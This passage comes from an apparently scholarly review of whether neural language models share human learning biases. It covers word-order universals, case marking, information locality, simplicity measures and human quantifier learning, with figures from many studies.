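Shuffled English differs from every known language in many ways at once. Researchers have also tested networks on much milder changes. In *She walked the park through*, the only change is that the preposition follows its noun, and every phrase stays intact. Languages that put verbs before objects, as English does, rarely have this order. If such a language is harder for a network to learn, neither randomness nor broken phrases can be the reason, so the result is more relevant to the tendencies that typologists have found.

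The differences should also be smaller. People can learn mismatched orders, since some attested languages have them, so a human-like network should learn them too, only somewhat more slowly or less accurately. Errors in an altered corpus or quirks of an invented grammar can easily hide a difference that small.

### Harmony and Universal 20

Greenberg's rule that verb-object languages tend to have prepositions is one of several related correlations between word orders. English puts auxiliaries before verb phrases (*will read the book*), forms of *be* before predicates (*is cold*) and nouns before *of*-phrases (*friends of Mary*). Japanese reverses each of these orders. The element whose position matches the verb's is usually the head of the phrase, and the one whose position matches the object's is usually its dependent, although linguists disagree about exactly what the pairs have in common.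 Languages that put heads on the same side of their dependents across phrases are called harmonic. English is mostly head-initial and Japanese is head-final.

Greenberg's Universal 20 concerns noun phrases that contain a demonstrative, a numeral and an adjective. When all three come before the noun, they follow the order of *these two fluffy dogs*. When all three come after it, they follow either the same order or its mirror image, *dogs fluffy two these*. Meaning may explain this. The adjective narrows down the kind of dog, the numeral counts dogs of that kind, and the demonstrative picks out the group. In orders that respect this scope, the adjective attaches to the noun first, then the numeral, then the demonstrative, each on the left or the right. This allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 24 conceivable orders. In Dryer's 2018 survey of 576 languages, 472 (82%) use one of these eight.

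### Six orders of subject, verb and object

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019) ran an early experiment on altered English in *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*. They moved the subjects and objects in about 35,000 training sentences to produce all six orders of subject, verb and object. Experts had already labelled the sentences' grammatical structure, which avoided parser errors. The researchers then removed one verb from each sentence and trained an LSTM to decide, from the text on both sides of the gap, whether the verb's subject and object were singular or plural.

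The last column gives the percentage of sentences in which another of the verb's noun phrases, opposite in number to the subject, stood between the subject and the verb.

| Order | Example | Subject correct | Object correct | Misleading noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb-object | The man eats the apples | 95.4% | 87.3% | 13% |
| Subject-object-verb | The man the apples eats | 90.6% | 79.2% | 78% |
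| Verb-subject-object | Eats the man the apples | 95.1% | 82.8% | 7% |
| Verb-object-subject | Eats the apples the man | 89.5% | 84.0% | 70% |
| Object-subject-verb | The apples the man eats | 93.6% | 78.9% | 15% |
| Object-verb-subject | The apples eats the man | 95.7% | 83.7% | 8% |

More common word orders were not consistently easier for the LSTM. Subject-object-verb, the most common order in the world's languages, was one of the hardest. The LSTM identified whether the subject was singular or plural most accurately in the object-verb-subject version, an order found in about 1% of languages. Its accuracy on subjects depended mostly on how often a misleading noun came between the subject and the verb.

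Ravfogel and colleagues suspected that the LSTM tended to treat the noun nearest the verb as its subject. To check, they removed every sentence with a direct object from the subject-object-verb training text. In the remaining sentences, such as *The man sleeps*, the subject is both the first noun phrase in the clause and the one closest to the verb. In *The man the apples eats*, the first noun phrase is *the man*, but the closest to the verb is *the apples*. On sentences with an object, the LSTM was right 93% of the time when subject and object had the same number, but only 60% of the time when they differed. It had evidently leaned towards the closest noun, although nothing in its training favoured that noun over the first one.

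This is good evidence of a bias towards recent words, but weaker evidence about word order in general. The networks learned one task, not the whole language, and the phrases inside each sentence kept their English order.

### Invented languages with reversible orders

White and Cotterell avoided the second problem by generating 64 languages from one invented grammar. Word order made almost no difference to their LSTMs, which reached similar perplexities on all 64. Their transformers did much better on some languages than on others and tended to do better on head-final orders. They did about as well on the rare object-verb-subject order as on the common subject-object-verb order.

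The transformers did not favour harmony either. For most pairs of phrase types, having the heads on the same side made little difference to perplexity, and for some pairs perplexity rose. It was higher, for example, when verbs came before objects and nouns came before relative clauses, although that combination is typical of verb-object languages. The placement of prepositions, the textbook example of harmony, showed no strong tendency to match that of the other phrases.

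White and Cotterell found that LSTMs learned the different word orders about equally well, and they present this as contradicting the earlier experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues. But White and Cotterell's grammar marks every subject and object, which may have removed the difficulty that separated the orders for LSTMs. When Ravfogel and colleagues added endings that identified subjects and objects, accuracy on subjects rose to about 99% in both the easiest and the hardest order. The two teams also used different measures. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the prediction of singular and plural, while White and Cotterell measured perplexity.

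Networks might come closer to human preferences if they had human-like limitations. Kuribayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models*, tested this with 23 types of model on nearly the same 64 grammars. They compared each model's perplexities with the number of languages that use each order, based on a database of 1,616 languages. Their models differed in three respects:

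- **Memory.** A simple recurrent network loses earlier words faster than an LSTM does, and a transformer can look back at all of them.
- **Syntax.** Some models predicted only words, while others also predicted the steps for building each sentence's phrase structure.
- **Parsing strategy.** A top-down model commits to a phrase before it has read any of it. A left-corner model waits until it has read the first part.

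The left-corner strategy can lead a model to favor harmony because it uses the most memory when one phrase sits in the middle of another, as in *The cat that the dog chased ran*. People also find such sentences difficult, and languages that mix head directions tend to produce more of them.

In most models, common orders tended to have lower perplexity. Left-corner models generally matched the world's languages better than top-down models and models that predicted only words. Tighter memory limits did not significantly improve the match across all models, but they did once the researchers excluded the models that learned phrase structure as a plain sequence of steps. No type of model reproduced the ranking of subject, verb and object orders. Object-verb-subject languages were too easy for the models, and subject-verb-object languages were too hard.

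These results suggest that human-like biases can produce some of the correlations, but not that ordinary networks have such biases. The syntactic models also received the correct phrase structure for every training sentence, which children do not. Since the researchers counted every language separately, some of the frequencies they tried to match may reflect shared ancestry.

Perplexity on sentences like those in the training text may also be the wrong test, because children have to understand sentences longer than most of those they have heard. In *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025) trained networks on short sentences and tested them on longer ones. Their 96 invented languages combined all six orders of subject, verb and object with 16 settings for other phrases, and included constructions missing from the earlier grammar,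 such as *the man whom I met*. The networks handled longer sentences better in languages with common word orders, and their performance was more closely linked to word-order frequency on these sentences than on sentences of the training length. Recurrent networks matched the world's languages better than transformers did. This supports the idea that limited memory helps to shape word order, and suggests that White and Cotterell might have found more human-like preferences with a harder test.

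### Do the invented languages predict the real ones?

*Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* compared 192 invented languages, which combined the six basic word orders with 32 settings for other phrases. Its lexicon had 50,000 made-up words, against about 1,400 in the earlier grammar. GPT-2-style models again did better on head-final languages. The position of relative clauses had the strongest effect. Placing them before the noun lowered perplexity by 4 to 7 points, although about four times as many natural languages place them after it.

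The ranking of basic word orders by ease of learning changed with the amount of text. With 5 megabytes, subject-object-verb languages were easiest on average. With 10 megabytes, the three orders with the verb before the subject were easiest, and subject-verb-object was hardest. Such an unstable ranking is poor evidence of a fixed learning bias.

The same study also examined models that other researchers had trained on 68 real languages, one model per language. To compare languages that use different alphabets and tokenisers, it divided the total surprisal of each text by the number of characters in its English translation. With 5 megabytes of training text, the median was 2.13 bits per English character for both subject-verb-object and subject-object-verb languages. With a gigabyte, it was 1.32 for subject-verb-object languages and 1.45 for subject-object-verb ones, so subject-verb-object,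 the hardest order in the larger invented corpora, was the easiest in real text.

The paper concludes that data, not the design of the network, determines these preferences. Subject-verb-object languages tend to have more and cleaner text online, and the models did best on the languages with the most resources. But in the paper's statistical analysis, a language's level of resources accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in the gap. The rest remained after the researchers also controlled for the complexity of word forms and the share of text taken from web pages. These controls are crude, and better measures of text quality might explain more, but the analysis does not rule out an effect of word order itself. The safer conclusion is that results from invented grammars do not predict which real languages a network will learn easily. In those grammars, verbs do not favour particular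 objects, so words that would usually help a reader predict the rest of a sentence do not.

### Breaking one correlation at a time

Xu and colleagues kept real text and changed as little of it as possible. They made ten altered corpora by reversing one of five correlations at a time, in English and in Japanese. Their procedure had four steps:

1. A parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on.
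2. The program searches for the relevant type of link, such as the one between a verb and its object.
3. It expands both words into phrases by adding the words that depend on them, so that *book* becomes *the book*.
4. It makes the two phrases change places, and repeats this for any pairs inside them.

If a head has several dependents, the program moves them to the other side of the head and reverses their order. It counts prepositional phrases among a verb's objects, so *She put the book on the table* becomes *She on the table the book put*.

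| Pair | English | Altered English | Precision / recall, English | Precision / recall, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and object | She reads the book | She the book reads | 74% / 73% | 86% / 82% |
| Preposition and noun phrase | in the house | the house in | 79% / 82% | 86% / 89% |
| *Be* and what follows | The soup is cold | The soup cold is | 59% / 54% | 55% / 55% |
| Auxiliary and verb phrase | She will read the book | She read the book will | 96% / 96% | 73% / 83% |
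| Noun and *of*-phrase | friends of Mary | of Mary friends | 80% / 80% | 81% / 81% |

The researchers trained two types of transformer on about 100 million words of each corpus. GPT-2 small predicts the next word, and LTG-BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The results depended on the measure. Measured by perplexity, the altered languages were at a clear disadvantage only in English, and mostly during training rather than at the end.

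A more targeted test showed a clearer preference. Xu and colleagues paired unseen sentences with their altered versions and checked whether each network gave the higher probability to the order it had been trained on. All the networks did far better than the 50% expected from guessing, so they had learned the unusual orders. But in all ten comparisons, the networks trained on the real order were significantly more accurate over the course of training, though some of the gaps were tiny, especially for GPT-2.

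Third, the researchers tested general grammar with BLiMP and its Japanese counterpart, altered to match. The networks trained on real orders did significantly better in six of the ten comparisons, or in four after correcting for the number of tests. So reversing one correlation also slightly impaired the learning of other rules, though not consistently.

Errors in the corpora can also affect the targeted test most, because its test sentences contain them too. But they probably do not explain the whole pattern, since the networks learned the English auxiliary swap less well than the real order even though the swap was 96% precise. That figure comes from only 40 sentences, however, and the significance tests have the weakness described earlier. Overall, the results suggest that networks have a weak preference for harmonic orders, which mainly affects how fast they learn.

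### Orders inside the noun phrase

Universal 20 provides a test with orders that no known language uses. Yang and colleagues rearranged noun phrases in English, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese into five fixed orders. For the English phrase *the three fantastically interesting books*, the versions were:

| Order | Example | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, numeral, adjective, noun | the three fantastically interesting books | many, including English and Chinese |
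| Determiner, numeral, noun, adjective | the three books fantastically interesting | many, including Italian and Portuguese |
| Determiner, adjective, noun, numeral | the fantastically interesting books three | few |
| Noun, numeral, determiner, adjective | books three the fantastically interesting | none |
| Adjective, numeral, noun, determiner | fantastically interesting three books the | none |

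The three attested orders respect scope and the two unattested ones do not.

Perplexity did not separate the attested orders from the unattested ones. All five fixed orders had lower perplexity than real text in all four languages, probably because a fixed order removes variation, though the difference was significant only in English. Perplexity rose when the researchers randomly scrambled the same words inside noun phrases, so the networks were sensitive to changes in their order.

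Yang and colleagues therefore also used the minimal-pair score described earlier, which they call ΔGenScore. It is the share of pairs in which the network trained on real text assigns higher probability to the order it was trained on, minus the same share for the network trained on reordered text.

The two unattested orders had positive scores in all four languages, so the networks trained on them were less consistent about their own order. The attested orders had mixed scores in Italian and Portuguese, as we would expect if networks favoured the orders that people use. But in English and Chinese, all five scores were positive.

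One of the five was the usual English order, and for that order the test cannot be measuring a preference for common orders. The test includes only sentences that the program changed. When the program puts English phrases into their usual order, it changes only exceptions, such as *a beautiful five days*, and perhaps some phrases that the parser labelled wrongly. A network trained on real English has seen such exceptions, unlike one trained on the regularised text. Some of the positive scores for other orders may also reflect how consistent the text is. The best evidence for a human-like preference is the contrast in Italian and Portuguese between unattested and attested orders, and it rests on two closely related languages.

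Another approach is to remove the evidence about order and see what a network does without it. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* used a program to edit about 100 million tokens of English Wikipedia. The program replaced every noun phrase that had more than one of the three types of modifier with versions that had only one, so a sentence about *these two dogs* became one about *these dogs* and another about *two dogs*. The models were then tested on pairs such as *these two dogs* and *two these dogs*, neither of which fits any pattern in the remaining text.

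Preference was measured as the difference between the log probabilities of the two orders, given the words before them. The smallest model (52 million weights) preferred the order that respects scope in 76.0% of 150 pairs, the middle one in 73.3%, and the largest (350 million weights) in 70.0%. All three figures are significantly above 50%.

The strength of the preference depended on the modifiers. For a demonstrative with a numeral, the two smaller models chose the human-like order in 94% of pairs and the largest in 80%. The preference was weakest for a demonstrative with an adjective, as in *these fluffy dogs*. This combination typically produces the strongest preference in experiments with people, so the networks shared the human tendency, but its strength varied differently across modifiers.

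One possible explanation is word association. Adjectives tend to go with particular nouns (*fluffy* with *dogs*), while *these* goes with almost any plural noun. A learner that kept associated words together would put the adjective closest to the noun. The study measured association with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. The average was 3.24 for adjectives, 2.59 for numerals and 0.82 for demonstratives, which fits this explanation. But association did not predict the models' choices in individual pairs. Putting the more strongly associated modifier next to the noun matched those choices only 52% to 54% of the time.

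Another possibility is that the models learned the order indirectly from other English phrases. The program did not count *the* as a modifier, so phrases like *the two dogs* and *the fluffy dogs* stayed in the training text. A network that treated *these* like *the* could infer that *these* comes first. This would explain the strong result for *these two dogs*, but it would also predict a strong preference for *these fluffy dogs*, which the models did not show. It also would not explain why they tended to put numerals before adjectives. The experiment therefore shows that a network can come to prefer the human-like order without seeing examples of it, but not whether the preference comes from the network's design or from other patterns in English.

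### Marking subjects and objects

Languages can also mark nouns to show who did what. When Ravfogel and colleagues let the order of subject, verb and object vary freely from sentence to sentence, the LSTM identified the subject's number in 88.6% of cases and the object's in 74.1%. When they added an ending to each noun to show its role and number, accuracy rose to 99.2% and 98.7%. This fits the tendency of languages with case marking to have freer word order. But the endings almost reveal the answer, so any competent learner should improve.

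Many languages mark only some subjects or objects. In Hebrew, *Dani pagash et ha-student* ("Dani met the student") has the marker *et* before the object, while *Dani pagash student* ("Dani met a student") does not. Linguists call this differential argument marking. Across languages, the markers usually go on less typical cases, such as definite objects, since most objects are indefinite. Languages also apply such rules to objects far more often than to subjects.

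Deng, Xu and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking*, tested both tendencies. They inserted markers into English film subtitles according to 18 rules and trained GPT-2 small from scratch on each version. Marking depended on whether a noun phrase was animate, definite or a pronoun. In twelve rules, it depended on the subject alone or the object alone, and in the other six on a comparison of the two. Half the rules marked less typical cases, as human languages do, and half did the opposite. They then gave each network 1,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the marker was present, and counted how often the network preferred the correct sentence.

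Among the twelve simpler rules, the networks averaged about 85% on those that marked less typical cases and 68% on their opposites. They did only slightly better with objects (79%) than with subjects (74%), so they clearly showed the human tendency to mark less typical cases but barely showed the tendency to mark objects rather than subjects. In a separate test, the networks almost always identified where in the sentence a marker should go, so their errors were in when to use one.

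Frequency may explain the first result, because rules for less typical cases add a marker less often, almost by definition. The six simpler rules of this kind applied to 7–31% of the clauses that the program could alter, and their opposites to 69–93%. Deng and colleagues found that rules that add more markers were harder to learn overall (correlation −0.56). They argue that frequency is not the whole explanation, because it did not predict accuracy within the successful group. But that group contains only six rules, each trained once, and all of them apply less often than any of the opposites. A fairer test would choose sentences so that both types of rule add markers equally often.

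The lack of a preference for marking objects is also hard to interpret. Deng and colleagues suggest that this preference arises in human languages through conversation and historical change, because speakers first mark objects that have unexpectedly become the topic, and that training on next-word prediction does not reproduce this pressure. However, English verbs still agreed with their subjects in the altered text, which may have made the rules for subjects easier to learn and hidden a preference for marking objects.

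## What makes a system easy for a network

Shuffled versions of English give the clearest clue to what makes a language easy for a network to learn. The further apart a shuffle could move related words, the worse GPT-2 learned the resulting language. Kallini and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 has a bias towards information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together.

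### Measuring locality

Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurement. Their m-local entropy is the average uncertainty about the next token for a reader who remembers only the m − 1 tokens before it:

H(m) = −Σ p(c, y) log p(y | c)

Here c runs over all contexts of m − 1 tokens and y over all possible next tokens. Ordinary entropy assumes a reader who remembers all the preceding tokens. A reordering that a reader can undo leaves the language's ordinary entropy unchanged, but it can still raise the m-local entropy by moving words that help predict the next token outside the m − 1 token context.

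Someya and colleagues took about five million tokens of English newspaper text, made 123 reordered versions of it, and trained small LSTMs and transformers on each. The table gives the uncertainty they estimated for some of these versions.

| Version | Given the previous token | Given the previous three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6.67 | 2.92 |
| Full reversal | 6.98 | 2.98 |
| Odd-numbered tokens, then even | 7.87 | 3.74 |
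| Shuffled in threes | 8.12 | 3.68 |
| Shuffled in fives | 8.33 | 3.88 |
| Shuffled in sevens | 8.47 | 4.03 |
| Fixed shuffle | 8.77 | 4.60 |

The shuffled languages ranked in much the same order of difficulty for GPT-2. In the new experiment, uncertainty about the next token given the previous three accounted for about 92% of the variation in test loss between corpora, for both LSTMs and transformers.

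Reversing a text barely changes the measure, which is the uncertainty about a token given the three before it. This uncertainty equals the entropy of a run of four tokens minus the entropy of a run of three. Reading a text backwards produces the same runs, each in reverse, so both entropies stay the same except at the edges of sentences. This explains why reversed English was much easier for GPT-2 than other altered versions.

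The 92% mostly reflects differences between a few families of corpora, since 100 of the 124 are shuffles within small windows and 20 are fixed shuffles. Someya and colleagues also estimated uncertainty by counting short sequences in a text and then using the counts to predict that same text, which makes the estimate too low, especially for longer contexts. To avoid both problems, they generated 225 artificial languages with small random machines that emit symbols as they move among 16 to 32 states. They could calculate the entropies of these languages exactly. Both types of network again did worse, relative to a perfect learner, when local entropy was higher. Someya and colleagues acknowledge that all of this evidence is correlational.

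The measure also clarifies a dispute about the altered languages. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* argues that the hard ones are just more complex. Local entropy is an independent measure of complexity, and by it the hard languages are more complex, even the even-odd language. But complexity in this sense means that a language's words do not help predict their neighbours. If human languages tend to avoid that too, the network's difficulty reflects a bias that it shares with them.

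### Why nearby cues are easier

It is not obvious why the distance between tokens should matter in a transformer. A transformer can use any earlier token directly, and it has to learn to tell how far apart two tokens are by using a signal about position. One possible reason is that ordinary text contains more short-range connections than long-range ones, so the network is trained on more of them.

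*Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* ruled this out with invented languages in which every connection has the same length. The languages use six letters, a to f, in groups of three. The first letter of a group is random and determines the other two. One generator might always move one step through the alphabet, giving *abc def*, and another two steps, giving *bdf ace*. The control language puts these strings end to end:

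abcdefbdface

The test language interleaves them, taking one letter from each in turn:

abbdcfdaecfe

In the test language, the preceding letter doesn't help predict the next one, because it comes from the other generator. The useful letter is two places back, or nine places back with nine generators. The two languages have the same entropy. In both, one letter in three is a free choice among six, so the lowest possible average loss is (ln 6)/3, or about 0.60.

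GPT-2 small, starting from random weights, came within 1% of this minimum on every language, but it took much longer on the interleaved ones. For long stretches its loss was no better than random guessing, which never happened with the controls, and the delay generally grew with the distance. So in this experiment locality affected how fast the network learned but not how well it learned in the end. This could help explain why gaps between real and altered languages sometimes fade during training, although six-letter languages are very different from English. Interleaving also makes the connections cross one another, which might itself slow learning.

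Nearby cues may have an advantage because GPT-2 predicts a text in order, each token from the ones before it. Attention gives those earlier tokens weights that add up to 1. At the start of training the weights are roughly equal, so the network roughly averages the tokens in view. When it predicts the second token, only the first is in view, so a cue one place back makes up the whole average. A cue nine places back can't help until nine tokens are in view, and then it makes up only a ninth of the average. The nearer cue therefore gives a stronger signal from the start, and training can build on it.

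A model that fills in hidden words from both sides never gets this head start, because it always sees the whole text. In the same study, such a model, DeBERTa-v3, learned the interleaved languages about as quickly as the controls. That fits the explanation, but DeBERTa also handles position differently from GPT-2, so the order of prediction may not be the only cause.

Trained models favor recent words. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) measured how much each position in the context contributes to the next-word prediction in four left-to-right transformers. The most recent and the earliest words had extra influence. This pattern stayed stable when the researchers scrambled the words, so it does not depend on the particular text. The bias toward recent words could still come from training, since a model trained on ordinary text learns that recent words are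 useful.

### Simplicity depends on the symbols

Another explanation is that networks learn simple systems more easily. To test it, researchers need a measure of simplicity that does not refer to learning. The usual one is minimum description length, the length of the shortest formula that expresses a meaning in a fixed set of symbols. For example, "every A is B" can be written as A ⊆ B or as A \ B = ∅ (nothing is in A but outside B), and its description length is the length of the shorter formula, A ⊆ B.

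van de Pol, Lodder and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifiers satisfying semantic universals have shorter minimal description length*, generated tens of thousands of quantifiers from a set of logical symbols. Quantifiers that obey the universals of monotonicity, quantity and conservativity had shorter descriptions on average. Languages might therefore favour them because they are simple to represent, with ease of learning as a side effect. The average hides some ties, though. "Not all" and "not only" are equally long, and networks learned these two equally fast.

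Networks tend to learn simple meanings more easily. *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Carcassi and Szymanik, 2022) compared the length of the logical formula that describes a Boolean category (one defined only by yes-or-no features, such as "red or round") with the effort networks need to learn it. The two measures gave similar predictions, but how similar depended heavily on which logical operators the formulas could use.

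Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik show that the length of a category's shortest formula depends heavily on which operators formulas can use. Four binary features give 2⁴ = 16 kinds of object and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to divide them into members and non-members. With nine operators, every one of these categories has a formula of at most 8 symbols. With only NAND ("not both"), some need 16 symbols, and with only OR and NOT, some need 35.

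Changing the operators can also reverse which of two categories is simpler. With OR and NOT, "A or B" needs one operator and "A and B" needs four: NOT (NOT A OR NOT B). With AND and NOT, "A and B" needs one and "A or B" needs four. No learner's order of difficulty can match both rankings, so the claim that networks prefer simple categories is incomplete unless the operators are specified.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that in 2023 Carcassi and Szymanik tried to infer a learner's operators from which categories it found hard, using simulated learners whose operators they knew. The method identified the operators in well under 1% of the simulated experiments, mainly when there were few operators and the learner had a strong bias towards simplicity.

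### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity seems to avoid the choice of symbols. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal computer print it. If we switch from computer U to computer V, we can always give V a translator for U's programs and then run the same program. So

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

where c is the length of the translator and does not depend on x. The same holds in the other direction, so the two measures can never differ by more than a constant.

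This is little help for word meanings, because a constant of 100 bits, though trivial for an encyclopaedia, could reverse any ranking of meanings that differ by 5 bits. Researchers also can't compute K exactly, so they estimate it with compression methods, which require them to write each quantifier as a string of digits first.

Which of two quantifiers is simpler to describe can depend on the order in which we list the cases. Suppose we list the possible numbers of red dots from 0 to 7 and write 1 where a quantifier is true and 0 where it is false. "At least 4" becomes 00001111, and "an even number of" becomes 10101010. A method that stores runs of identical digits needs two runs for "at least 4" and eight for "an even number of". If we list the even numbers first (0, 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7), "at least 4" becomes 00110011, with four runs, and "an even number of" becomes 11110000, with two.

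Van de Pol and colleagues found lower approximate Kolmogorov complexity for monotone quantifiers than for non-monotone ones, but no robust pattern for quantity or conservativity.

### Is ease of learning just simplicity?

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik used the learning data of Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld to compare the two explanations for monotonicity. They fitted a regression that predicted how monotone each quantifier was from its description length, its ease of learning, or both. Adding ease of learning to description length improved the prediction significantly, but adding description length to ease of learning improved it very little.

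They conclude that learning explains the universal better than logical complexity does. The analysis shows that ease of learning doesn't simply reflect this particular measure of description length. But description lengths based on a different set of operators might have predicted monotonicity better. The regression also takes ease of learning as given, so it doesn't explain why monotone quantifiers are easy to learn.

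Futrell and Mahowald name low sensitivity as another bias of neural networks, alongside information locality. A rule has low sensitivity if small changes to the input rarely change the answer. In a scene with seven dots, switching any dot between red and not red changes whether the number of red dots is even, but it changes whether at least 4 are red only when the count moves between three and four. Averaged over all colourings of the seven dots as red or not red, the number of dots whose switch would change the answer is 7 for "an even number of" and about 2.2 for "at least 4". Low sensitivity could therefore explain why networks have difficulty learning "an even number of". However, the average for "at least 6 or at most 2" is 2.3, so in scenes of this size the bias would hardly explain why networks learned "at least 4" sooner than "at least 6 or at most 2".

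Other evidence suggests that a short description does not always make a system easier to learn. *Understanding Boolean Function Learnability on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that smaller logical formulas could be harder for networks to learn, possibly because fewer examples made them true. The quantifier experiments avoided this imbalance between true and false examples.

For whole altered languages, locality predicts difficulty better than the length of the rule does. Full reversal and the even-odd rule are both short, but only the even-odd rule was much harder for GPT-2 to learn. No comparable test exists for quantifiers.

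### The design of the network

Some preferences come from particular features of the network. GPT-2 processes text as tokens, which can be parts of words, so it counts tokens more easily than words. This may also explain why shuffling tokens hurts its learning more than shuffling whole words, since the pieces of a word predict each other strongly and are among the most useful local cues.

The bias towards locality does not seem to depend on GPT-2's position signal, since the main findings held without it. But the signal did matter in a smaller experiment, in which Kallini and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could use a network's internal activity to distinguish noun phrases, verb phrases and other phrase types. With the signal, the reversed languages did not clearly differ from their control. Without it, the network trained on partially reversed English did worse than the others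 for the first 2,000 steps. The signal may therefore help a network handle a rule that cuts across phrases.

A network's design can also make a language impossible for it to learn. In the experiment with interleaved letters, two older models that fill in hidden words, BERT and RoBERTa, never did better than chance, so the researchers used DeBERTa instead. They suspect that the older models mix information about letters and positions at the start, so that an average over a long text in which all letters are equally common contains almost nothing useful. GPT-2 learned the same languages almost perfectly, so they are not intrinsically unlearnable.

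The training task matters as well. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* describes a 2020 experiment by Thomas McCoy and colleagues on grammar rules that depend on phrase structure. Networks came to prefer such rules only if phrase structure was built into their design. Hints were not enough for networks that processed sentences as plain sequences. But Futrell and Mahowald point to later work in which language models learned the phrase-based rule for forming questions from the same examples when researchers gave them a more realistic training objective. So a network's failure to find a human-like rule may have more to do with its training task than with its design.

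### No free lunch

David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems, published in the 1990s, show precisely why every learner needs a bias. Suppose a learner has seen 10 of the 16 kinds of object from the earlier example and knows which of them belong to a category. The other six can each be in or out, so 2⁶ = 64 categories still fit. Each unseen object belongs to 32 of them, so if all 64 are equally likely, any guess about that object has a 50% chance of being right, whatever method the learner uses. Averaged over all possible categories, no learner does better than any other on examples it has not seen.

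Learners succeed in practice because the categories they meet are not a random sample of all possible ones. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* studies networks trained on some of the possible inputs and tested on the rest. It treats a network's bias as a prior, the probability of each function before the network has seen any data, and argues that this prior favours simple functions. Such a bias helps when most patterns in the world are simple and hurts otherwise.

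The theorem has limited consequences for the debate about impossible languages. It implies that no ranking of difficulty can hold for every learner over every conceivable system. It does not predict which systems will be hard for a given network, or whether human languages will be among the easy ones. Two learners could also still agree on the relative difficulty of a restricted set of systems, such as the meanings that languages might plausibly give to words.

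### Do all general learners agree?

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik build their conjecture on this last possibility. In October 2026 they proposed the "ease-of-learning invariance thesis", which holds that meanings have the same order of difficulty for all sufficiently general learners, and that semantic universals follow this order. If the thesis is true, it supports the linking assumption for word meanings, because people are general learners too.

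The thesis is modeled on the invariance of Kolmogorov complexity. Different learners may need very different amounts of effort overall, just as different computers may need longer or shorter programs, but they should agree on which meanings are harder, up to something like an additive constant. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the proof for programs relies on one computer running a translator for another. An LSTM has no similar way to learn as a transformer does, so nothing guarantees that the two will agree. And if the thesis allows a constant, it predicts agreement only about meanings that differ greatly in difficulty.

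The main evidence for the thesis is that the order of difficulty among quantifiers is largely the same for LSTMs and transformers. Someya and colleagues add some support from outside word meanings. They found that local entropy predicted difficulty almost equally well for both architectures.

Other results count against the thesis, at least as a claim about language in general. White and Cotterell's transformers preferred some word orders, while their LSTMs learned all of them about equally well. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that the preferred orders changed with the model's parsing strategy. The gaps in difficulty can also change with model size, though the order of difficulty may stay the same. Defenders can reply that the thesis is about meanings, not word order.

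If the LSTMs and transformers received the scenes in the same code, their agreement on quantifiers could reflect that code as much as the meanings. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik argue that Kolmogorov complexity only moves the arbitrary choice from the description language to the way the mind encodes objects, and the same objection applies to networks. In their book, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik acknowledge that the null result for conservativity may partly reflect a code that treats the two sets symmetrically. The result for colour terms also depends on coordinates that already match human vision. A stronger test would train several types of network on the same meanings in several codes, and check whether the ranking of meanings by ease of learning changes more with the network or with the code.

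The thesis also does not specify which learners are general enough or which sets of meanings are natural enough. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik call this the central problem of their programme. Until they solve it, a defender can dismiss any disagreement between two networks by saying that one of them is not general enough or that the meanings were not natural enough.

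## Whether people find the same systems easy

The linking assumption is that what is easy for a network is also easy for a person. Researchers can test it by teaching people the same systems they taught the networks, if the systems are small enough to learn in one sitting. They have done this most thoroughly for quantifiers.

### Teaching adults the quantifiers from the network experiments

In *Adult learning of a novel quantifier tracks semantic universals*, Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik (2026) taught the invented word *gleeb* to 395 English-speaking adults recruited online, each of whom learned one of eight meanings. On each of 84 trials, they saw a sentence like "Gleeb of the squares are red" above a row of one to eight shapes, pressed a key for true or false, and then found out whether they were right. They then did 12 more trials without feedback. The words *of the* signalled that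 *gleeb* was a quantifier, since English uses them in phrases like *most of the squares*. The researchers excluded 23 people who failed an attention check, which left 44 to 50 for each meaning.

| Meaning of *gleeb* | Type | Average accuracy in the test | People with at least 10 of 12 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | upward monotone | 81% | 51% |
| At most 2 | downward monotone | 67% | 30% |
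| Between 3 and 6 | convex but not monotone | 67% | 22% |
| An even number of | not convex | 58% | 22% |
| The first 3 | depends on order | 70% | 24% |
| The last 3 | depends on order | 70% | 23% |
| Not all | conservative | 67% | 43% |
| Not only | not conservative | 53% | 4% |

Someone guessing would average 50% and have about a 2% chance of getting 10 of 12 right. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high for "at least 3" as for "between 3 and 6", and 3.6 times as high as for "an even number of". The odds were 1.9 times as high for "at least 3" as for "the first 3" or "the last 3", and 2.2 times as high for "not all" as for "not only". All the differences were statistically significant.

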